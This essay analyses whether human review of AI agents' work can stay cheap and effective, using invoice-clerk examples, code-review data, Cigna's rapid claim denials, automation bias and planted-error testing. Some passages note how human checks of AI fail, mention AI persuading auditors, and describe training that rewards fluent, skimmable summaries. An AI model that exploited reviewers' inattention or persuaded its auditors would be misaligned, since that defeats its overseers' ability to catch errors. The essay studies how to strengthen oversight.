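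The timing of the removal can also help show the reason for it. If a company lets its clerks go when a rival starts paying suppliers within seconds, and its own agent is no more accurate than before, the likely reason is the delay caused by human review. If it lets them go after a new model cuts errors tenfold, and the review queue is as short as ever, the clerks had probably stopped adding enough. Pressure to move faster and gains in accuracy will often arrive together, because a new model tends to be both faster and more accurate.

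An experiment could separate the two explanations. A large company could give half of its review teams, chosen at random, a tool that cuts the time per check, and plant errors to check that the catch rate stays the same. If reviewers are removed because they cost too much, the teams with the tool should keep more of them over the next year or two. The company could also tell some managers, chosen at random, how many planted errors their reviewers catch. If managers remove reviewers because they think reviewers add little, those who learn that their reviewers catch most of the errors should keep more of them, even though the reviews cost as much as before.

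The company would also need to compare the agent alone, the reviewer alone and the two together on the same cases, counting false alarms. It should also try showing the reviewer only the cases the agent is unsure about, since that worked in the fact-checking experiment. If the pair still does no better than the agent alone, making the reviewer faster won't improve the results, and the only reasons to keep a person would be authority, values or accountability. If the pair does better but managers still remove the reviewer, making review cheaper could change their minds, unless the errors it prevents would have cost the company nothing.

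## Can oversight get cheaper as fast as AI work does?

Even where a cheaper check would persuade a company to keep its reviewer, checks have to keep getting cheaper as AI improves. Suppose an AI works on a job for nine hours and a person then checks the result for one hour. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours instead of ten, and the check takes up 53% of that time instead of 10%. A rival that skips the check finishes in 0.9 hours. The company used to take 11% longer than that rival and now takes more than twice as long, even though its reviewer is no slower. For the check to take up only 10% of the job again, the reviewer would have to finish it in six minutes.

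A faster AI also makes faster checking more valuable. Halving the hour of review used to shorten the job by 5% and now shortens it by 26%, so a company that intends to keep its reviewer has more reason to buy her better tools. But dropping the review shortens the job by 53%, which may be hard to resist in a race like those between AI labs. A company whose customers can wait an hour could instead run many jobs at once and hire more reviewers. It would finish as much work as its AI can do, but its wage bill for reviewers would grow in proportion to the work.

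A check is also worth less when the agent is more accurate. By the break-even condition, making errors ten times rarer cuts the check's value to a tenth. If each error costs $500, the invoice clerk can spend up to two minutes on a check when the agent gets 0.5% of invoices wrong, but only 12 seconds when it gets 0.05% wrong. Cutting her check from ten minutes to 90 seconds therefore keeps it worthwhile through one tenfold improvement in the agent but not through the next. If the company trusts the better agent with larger payments, so that each error costs $5,000, she can again spend up to two minutes at an error rate of 0.05%.

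### Tasks ten times as long each year

Companies also give better agents longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. METR (2026) estimates that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold a year.

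If review time grows in proportion to task length, reviewers would have to become ten times faster every year to keep spending the same time on each task. No tool for human reviewers described so far comes close. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built for reading agents' records cut review time by 5%, and AI support for Swedish radiologists produced a one-time 44% reduction in their readings.

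The trend is less discouraging for human checks because a model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon. Suppose a 27-hour task is worth $1,620, or $60 an hour, and an undetected failure costs the company that much. A reviewer who catches 80% of failures is worth up to $648 per task, enough to pay for almost 11 hours of checking. Better AI makes it uneconomic to check the old, easy tasks, but it also creates harder ones that are worth paying people to check. People could keep a role by moving to those tasks, provided they can judge them.

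METR's pace is also an uncertain guide to how fast reviewers' work will grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress on real work may also be slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared task lengths estimated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times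 Google's.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu model the whole economy as a race between two costs. They number tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate. The cost of automating task *i* is

*i*/*K*

where *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. The cost of verifying it is

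*w* × *t*/*S*

where *w* is the verifier's wage, *t* is the time before the outcome shows whether the work was right, and *S* is the verifier's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to find out whether an investment was a mistake. Catalini, Hui and Wu charge for that whole wait, even if the active checking takes ten minutes, because the verifier remains liable until the result is known.

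Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the human wage, and verify the result when they can afford to. These two conditions sort work into four zones, which this table illustrates with tasks from the invoice company.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: matching an invoice to its order | Runaway risk zone: choosing a supplier for a ten-year contract |
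| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: inspecting a delivery for damage | Pure tacit zone: winning the trust of a supplier's founder |

As *K* grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Suppose firms can afford to verify half of all tasks, easy and hard alike. The share of tasks in the runaway risk zone then rises from 10% when AI can cheaply do 20% of tasks to 50% when it can cheaply do all of them.

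Firms use AI in that zone because they keep the savings while others bear some of the losses. Suppose an agent saves a company $100 by drafting a contract, and a proper check would cost $60. Without the check, the company expects to lose $20 from bad drafting and its customers expect to lose $50. The company skips the check because it makes $80 that way and only $40 if it pays for one. When the customers' losses are included, the unchecked contract is worth $30, which is $10 less than the checked one. The losses may also stay hidden for a while. One of the paper's examples is software that passes every test but contains a vulnerability that nobody notices until something triggers it.

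The paper also describes how verification could become more expensive. People build experience by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the supply of future experts. In the simplified model, long-run experience is proportional to the hours a person spends on routine work and practice. If automation cuts those hours from ten a week to two, experience eventually falls by 80%, and verifying anything costs five times as much. Eight hours a week of simulated practice would prevent this.

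Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend such practice, along with tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly. They want AI systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight weakens, and liability rules that make firms pay for the harm they cause. They also propose limiting how much AI a firm deploys according to how much it can verify. In their model, the harm from unverified work is

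(1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*

where *τ* measures how well the AI's behaviour matches what people want, *s* is the share of its work that people can verify, and *L* is the amount of AI labour. A firm that raised its verified share from 60% to 80% would halve the unverified part, so it could deploy twice as much AI for the same harm. Under such a limit, investing in oversight would let a firm grow faster.

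### Does biology limit checking?

Catalini, Hui and Wu prove that, in their model, the gap between what AI can do and what people can verify widens as computing power grows, if nothing else changes. This follows almost immediately from the formulas, because computing power (*K*) lowers the cost of automation but doesn't appear in the cost of verification. The interesting question is whether *K* should lower the cost of verification too. They call that cost "biologically bottlenecked", but they don't estimate it from data. They also take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given.

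Biology limits how many hours a person can work and how fast she can read, but it doesn't fix how much she can verify in an hour. In the model, a tool that reveals mistakes sooner reduces *t* and so makes verification cheaper. If AI progress produces such tools, *K* belongs in both formulas, and which cost falls faster is an empirical question.

The premise that human verification doesn't speed up is partly true by definition. When a check becomes measurable, as when a program can test whether code works, Catalini, Hui and Wu count it as execution rather than verification. Verification therefore excludes whatever machines learn to check, so the human part always looks as if it has failed to speed up. When a computer checks a mathematical proof line by line, for instance, most of the work counts as execution.

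They do consider AI systems that verify other AI systems, at a cost that falls as computing power grows, but they assume a large penalty because the two systems may share blind spots. The worry is reasonable. However, the size of the penalty is an assumption, and human checkers can also share those blind spots. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI classifier had missed.

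The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that AI improves more slowly at the judgment oversight requires than at work a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's less measurable tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is oversight work, so the first test is a direct example of AI falling short at helping people check AI. But it covers only one point in time, so it can't show how quickly models are catching up.

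### When developers wrote twice as much code

Software companies have already faced a surge of AI work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief ordered a doubling of output in June 2025. It measured output in pull requests, the packages of code changes that developers submit for review. Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026, and because more developers were contributing, the company's total rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

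This table shows how review changed for every 1,000 pull requests the company used to handle. The counts are calculated from the percentages that He and colleagues published.

| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewed by AI | 190 | 2,600 |
| Reviewed by a person | 890 | 2,110 |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 390 | 650 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 110 | 990 |

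People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment. The slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak, and still 73 in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human reviewers, who did not get faster at careful review.

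This is strong evidence that human review was a bottleneck at this company, but much weaker evidence that bypassing reviewers did harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Those measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain. But it may also be that many of the skipped reviews would have added little.

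The AI work didn't get cheaper, either. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while output per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. By April 2026 the company was spending about $19 on Claude Code for each pull request, which would buy 19 minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. Human review had become cheaper relative to the AI's work, and the pressure came from volume and delay rather than cost.

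*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the effect of AI further along the production process. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, it compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, saved 180% more "commits" (bundles of edits) and submitted about 150% more pull requests. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

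Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, much of it human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the effort that later stages require. If that later effort stays fixed and a 1% increase in code initially raises the next stage's output by 0.5%, then at this elasticity doubling the code raises that output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

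This is consistent with the bottleneck arithmetic, but it doesn't show that review is the bottleneck. Besides reviewing a pull request, people have to combine it with other work and decide what to release. Some limits are also outside the company, such as the time people have to try new apps, which faster review can't increase. The number of new apps grew in most of the four marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them.

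### Using AI to check results instead of steps

Some people think oversight can keep up with AI work because it can use the same advances in AI. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests reviewed by AI rose almost 14-fold, far more than the number submitted did. If those reviews are good, total oversight grew faster than the work, even though people did a smaller share of the reviewing.

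AI code review doesn't automatically reduce the workload of human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that it eliminates the difficulty of handling more code. Interviews suggested that teams often adopt AI review because they already have too much code to read, so the study can't show that the tools fail to help. But the tools do add some work, since 89% of developers said they check whether the AI's comments are valid. Only 13% used AI to decide which pull requests deserved their attention, so larger savings may be possible there.

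A person can also save time by checking outcomes instead of steps. In the figures from Demirer and colleagues, someone who reads every line of code has 17 times as much to read, while someone who approves each release has 30% more to approve. But each release now contains far more code, so approving it after a glance means little. The approval is more meaningful if the person can test whether the finished software does what customers need.

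The invoice clerk could compare each supplier's monthly statement with what the company paid, instead of reading invoices. With 200 suppliers and ten minutes for each, this would take about 33 hours a month. If software totals the payments, it would take no longer when the agent handles ten times as many invoices. She would find duplicate payments and unpaid bills, but she would miss a payment to a fraudster who sends no statement. She would also find wrong payments only after the money had gone.

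How well this works therefore depends on how soon the outcome is visible and whether anyone can reverse it. A duplicate payment to an honest supplier shows up within a month, and the supplier can return it. A bad ten-year contract may look fine for years. For decisions like that, someone has to examine the reasoning beforehand, and as AI work gets faster, that examination takes up a larger share of the total time.

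### Cheaper checks can mean more checking

Suppose the tools cut the clerk's check from ten minutes to 90 seconds. Checking 10,000 invoices a month then takes 250 hours instead of 1,667. The company might respond by letting the agent handle refunds, expense claims and small contracts as well, with a 90-second human check on each. Once the agent makes about 67,000 decisions a month, the clerks are back to 1,667 hours of checking.

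Economists call this a rebound effect: when something gets cheaper to use, people use more of it, which cancels some or all of the expected saving and can even raise total use. William Stanley Jevons described such a case in 1865, when Britain was burning more coal even as its steam engines became more efficient.

The rebound has to be large to cancel the saving in human time. If the agent costs $2 per decision and the check falls from $10 to $1.50, the total price of a checked decision falls from $12 to $3.50. Human hours rise only if this 71% price cut leads the company to use the agent more than 6.7 times as much. That is unlikely for invoices, because their number depends on how much the company buys. It is more plausible for software, because people can always think of another feature to build.

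At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests that people reviewed more than doubled, which shows that total human checking can grow while its share of the work shrinks. But this growth came from faster coding, so it doesn't show how companies respond when checking itself gets cheaper.

A large rebound would keep the clerks employed, which may appeal to anyone who wants to keep people involved in AI decisions, but it would also let more mistakes through. If the agent gets 0.5% of decisions wrong and the clerks catch 80% of those errors, they miss 10 a month at 10,000 decisions and 67 at the higher volume, even though they are as careful as before.

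Human hours would grow with the use of AI if the law required a human check on a fixed share of decisions, but not if it required a random audit of a fixed number. With 90-second checks, the 50 hours that used to cover 300 decisions would cover 2,000. If the clerks recognise every error they see, a sample of 2,000 gives them a 95% chance of noticing a problem that affects 0.15% of decisions. With a sample of 300, the problem would have to affect 1% of decisions for them to have the same chance.

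## Does cheap oversight still catch errors?

Cutting the invoice clerk's check from ten minutes to 90 seconds saves money only if she still catches most of the errors. A company can always make a check cheaper by having the reviewer do less, until the check is only a formality. Some companies design their checks that way. In other cases, reviewers who mean to do the job properly stop noticing mistakes.

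### Denying a claim in 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a health insurer can't reject a claim on medical grounds until one of its doctors has reviewed it. The insurer Cigna found a way to do these reviews at almost no cost. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 50,000 hours if each review had taken ten minutes.

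Cigna used a simple matching algorithm, not a modern AI model, to check each patient's test or procedure against a list of those it accepted for their diagnosis. When there was no match, a doctor signed the denial in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Cheap review led Cigna to refuse claims it used to pay. A denial had cost up to a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna saved money by paying small claims. In 2014 it estimated that adding one nerve test to the list of procedures reviewed cheaply would let it deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, which might not have covered the cost of a proper review.

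Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said nobody lost care as a result, because these reviews happen after treatment. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

At least one of the denials was wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency, and paid only when an outside reviewer overruled it, seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a doctor and kept appealing, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica later reported on a congressional letter to Cigna noting that about 80% of a different group of denials, for requests to authorise treatment in advance, were overturned on appeal. People probably appeal their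 strongest cases, so that rate can't be applied to all 300,000 denials.

When an insurer wrongly denies a claim and the patient pays the bill, the insurer saves money, so its loss from that error is negative in the break-even condition. A tool that helped Cigna's doctors read files faster would therefore have given the company no reason to have them read more.

### Why attentive people miss errors

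The invoice company loses money when its clerk misses an error, so it wants her to pay attention. She may still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. People reading a web agent's record accepted almost half of its wrong answers, though some of those errors may have been hard to spot. Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment is better evidence of bias, because people who saw the AI's verdict did worse than people without help on the cases the AI got wrong.

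Too much trust in the AI may be only part of the explanation. In another online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, but also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Warning such people not to trust the AI could make them discount its predictions even more without getting them to check more carefully.

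Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but they were not significantly worse at telling a target from its surroundings. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the pooled average. Still, it seems that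 people who miss rare targets could often have recognised them, so training the clerk to recognise errors may not help much.

Few of these studies used targets as rare as a good invoice agent's errors, and comparing two totals is easier than finding a knife in a crowded X-ray. But even a moderate effect would matter to the company. Suppose the clerk catches 80% of errors when 5% of invoices are wrong, but only 60% when the better agent cuts that to 0.5%. With the better agent, her 90-second check would then save $1.50 per invoice, the same as it costs, instead of the $2 it would save if she still caught 80%.

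Repetition makes this worse. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, testers stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session. A clerk whose time per invoice is cut from ten minutes to 90 seconds makes 320 decisions a day instead of 48. Breaks and shorter shifts may help with fatigue, but almost every invoice a rested clerk checks will still be correct.

Escalation makes errors more common among the invoices a clerk reviews. In the earlier example, 1% of the 10,000 invoices were wrong, compared with 15% of the 400 the agent was least sure about. A clerk who sees only those 400 has a good reason to keep looking. A random audit of 300 invoices would contain only about three errors, so she might be least alert when she is measuring the agent's error rate. The company could mix the audited invoices in with the escalated ones without telling her which are which, and about 9% of the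 invoices she reviews would then be wrong.

### Paying someone to stay alert

The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe a "human-AI contracting paradox" in which a company has to pay more to keep its reviewers attentive as AI gets more reliable. The company pays for results because a reviewer's effort is hard to observe. But when the AI is nearly always right, the results look much the same whether or not the reviewer makes an effort.

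Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this. A simplified case shows the logic. Let *e* again be the agent's error rate and *k* the clerk's catch rate when she reads properly. If she only clicks "approve", an invoice is right with probability 1 − *e*. If she reads it, the probability rises by *e* × *k*. Suppose the company pays her a bonus *R* for every invoice that turns out to be right, and that reading one properly costs her effort worth *a*. She will read it only if

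*R* > *a*/(*e* × *k*)

If the effort is worth 20 cents to her and she catches 80% of errors, the bonus must be at least $5 when the agent gets 5% of invoices wrong, and at least $50 when it gets 0.5% wrong. The company would pay almost $50 per invoice to prevent losses that average $2.

Spot checks don't solve this, because a company that pays the bonus only on the one invoice in 100 that it audits has to make each bonus 100 times as large. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as errors become rarer. The minimum they derive for more elaborate rules grows much more slowly. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, the same tenfold fall in errors raises that minimum by about 77%.

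The result depends on two assumptions that a company might get around. One is that pay can't go below zero, which rules out fines. In the simplified case, a $50 fine for each missed error would give the clerk the same reason to read as a $50 bonus, and a clerk who read would lose only five cents per invoice on average. But the company would have to find the errors she missed, and she might refuse a job that fined her for honest mistakes. The other assumption is that the company can't see the clerk's effort. Software can record whether she opened the purchase order, but not whether she read it.

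Experiments suggest that incentives affect attention, but less neatly than in the model. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) identifies badly designed incentives as a key cause of overreliance on AI, but found that bonuses tailored to the situation could make people rely on the AI less even when it was clearly better than they were. In a visual search study, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but rarity affected performance more than reward did.

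Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, says that instead of paying more, companies may delay adopting better AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. Escalation also requires AI to be predictable in this way.

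Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The company could put a deliberate mistake into 2% of the invoices and pay the clerk $12.50 for each one she corrects. Reading an invoice would then earn her an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $12.50 = 20 cents, enough to make the effort worthwhile however rarely the agent errs. In simulations of data labelling, planting errors cut the budget needed for a given precision by 70 to 80%, but those simulations used a formula to set the workers' effort. The model also leaves out false alarms. If the clerk loses nothing for rejecting a good invoice, she has a reason to reject anything that looks slightly odd.

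### Where to slow the reviewer down

Mitchell and colleagues think designers of AI agents should sometimes slow oversight down by adding friction at chosen moments, so that people have to think before they approve something. An invoice screen could make the clerk record her own decision before it shows the agent's, so that she doesn't anchor on it. When the stakes are high, the screen could have her state what evidence would change her mind, or give her several options instead of one to accept or reject.

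Each of these raises the cost of a check, which cheap oversight is meant to reduce. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on which invoices the company adds it to. Suppose a question takes the clerk another minute, or $1 of her time. If she answers it for all 10,000 invoices, it costs $10,000 a month. At $500 per error, she would have to catch another 20 of the 100 errors to cover that, which would raise her catch rate from 80% to 100%. If she answers it only for the 400 escalated invoices, it costs $400 a month, and catching one more of their 60 errors covers it.

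On the same numbers, checking a few invoices slowly is a better use of the clerk's time than checking them all quickly. Spending ten minutes on each of the 400 takes 67 hours and catches 48 errors. Spending ninety seconds on each of the 10,000 takes 250 hours and finds more only if the clerk still catches over 48% of errors. Mitchell and colleagues make compatible proposals: require fewer approvals, let people review related actions together, and leave to software whatever doesn't need judgment. A company can therefore make oversight cheaper and still catch errors if it cuts the number of checks more than the time spent on each. This works only if the agent or some rule can identify the risky decisions.

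Friction also has to give the reviewer something to do, since forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate the prevalence effect in earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues don't test their proposals, and they acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Many coding-agent users have switched off approval prompts when they could, so a company that wants friction probably shouldn't make it optional.

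Making oversight cheap still conflicts somewhat with catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI, because reviewers who lose that skill catch fewer errors. This could be expensive. *The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates that radiologists would have to read more than 90% of cases without decisive help from AI to preserve their unaided ability.

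### When AI helps the reviewer

An AI critic can point the clerk to likely errors, but it may be prone to the same mistakes as the agent it checks. If both use the same model, the critic may not flag a total that the agent misread. Different models can also miss the same errors, like the AI reviewers in Litvak's test that all missed the same seven deletions.

Oversight catches fewer errors if the clerk, to save time, reads only the invoices the critic marked. Suppose the critic catches 90% of errors, and a clerk who reads every invoice catches 80%. If they miss errors independently, only 2% get past both. If she reads only the marked invoices, at least 10% get through, because she never sees the errors the critic missed. A company can reduce this risk by giving her the original delivery record instead of the AI's summary of it, and by having her read some unmarked invoices.

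The clerk may also get an explanation from the agent, and AI is now very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The human experts included 56 elite debaters who had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. The paper lists the judgments of people who audit AI among the decisions that a misaligned system could influence.

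People in their experiment judged policy questions, which can't be settled by checking a delivery record, so it doesn't show that AI can persuade a clerk to pay a bad invoice. But an agent's explanations can cause problems even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve plans that sound fluent, developers count those approvals as successes, and training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim.

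Limiting an agent's explanations to about 50 words would save the clerk's time and might make them less persuasive. In the study, the debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write it, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered almost at once. At 240 words a minute, reading 294 words would take up most of a 90-second check, while reading 51 takes about 13 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had since had extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, which still left it as persuasive as a coached elite debater. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

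### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A company can't learn its clerk's catch rate from the errors she reports, since it doesn't know how many she missed. If it plants 100 errors among a month's invoices and she finds 80, her catch rate for errors of that kind is 80%, give or take eight percentage points. At 90 seconds each, the extra checks cost $150. Measuring her catch rate on 100 real errors instead would mean rechecking about 20,000 invoices at an error rate of 0.5%, which would cost $200,000 at $10 each. The company also has to create the planted errors, which it can make realistic by reusing the agent's past mistakes, and make sure its software never pays one the clerk misses.

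For years, airports have tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener spots it, the system reveals that it was a test. EU rules and US policy both require retraining for screeners who score too low. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats.

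That figure may overstate how well screeners perform. Screeners at the same airport judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. If screeners learn to spot the fakes, their scores no longer measure how well they would find a real weapon.

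Undercover tests in the United States produced far worse results. In 2015, ABC News reported that agents posing as passengers got fake weapons or explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Fortune (2017) reported that a source put the failure rate in another round that year "in the ballpark" of 80%, and that there were faults in equipment and procedures as well as among screeners. These results aren't directly comparable with the European score, because the tests took place in another country and covered the whole checkpoint. In one attempt, a screener patted down an agent and missed the fake explosive taped to his back, a failure that planted X-ray images could not have revealed.

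Planted errors are also useless if nobody collects the results. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no scores from planted images in 2013. Software problems had kept the system off for long periods on some new machines, and the security agency didn't analyse the scores nationally.

Planting errors can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%. Most of the gain was for the letter planted more often, where detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The improvement for the other letter was not statistically significant. A company that plants only duplicate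 invoices may therefore make its clerks better at finding duplicates but not at finding forged bank details.

This benefit costs more than measurement does. In the first experiment, Becker and colleagues added 50 planted searches to 250 real ones, or 20% more work. On 10,000 invoices at 90 seconds each, that would cost $3,000 a month. Planting may not be the best use of the money, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved. In an earlier experiment described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also raised false alarms, though Becker and colleagues saw no such rise.

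Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors, and suggest giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. They warn that testing reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the scores for other purposes.

Regulators could also plant errors to help enforce a law that requires human review. In a system like the one ProPublica described, a regulator could add claims that the insurer's own policy covers to the batch of denials awaiting a doctor's signature. If the doctors signed those denials too, the regulator would have direct evidence that their review wasn't catching errors.
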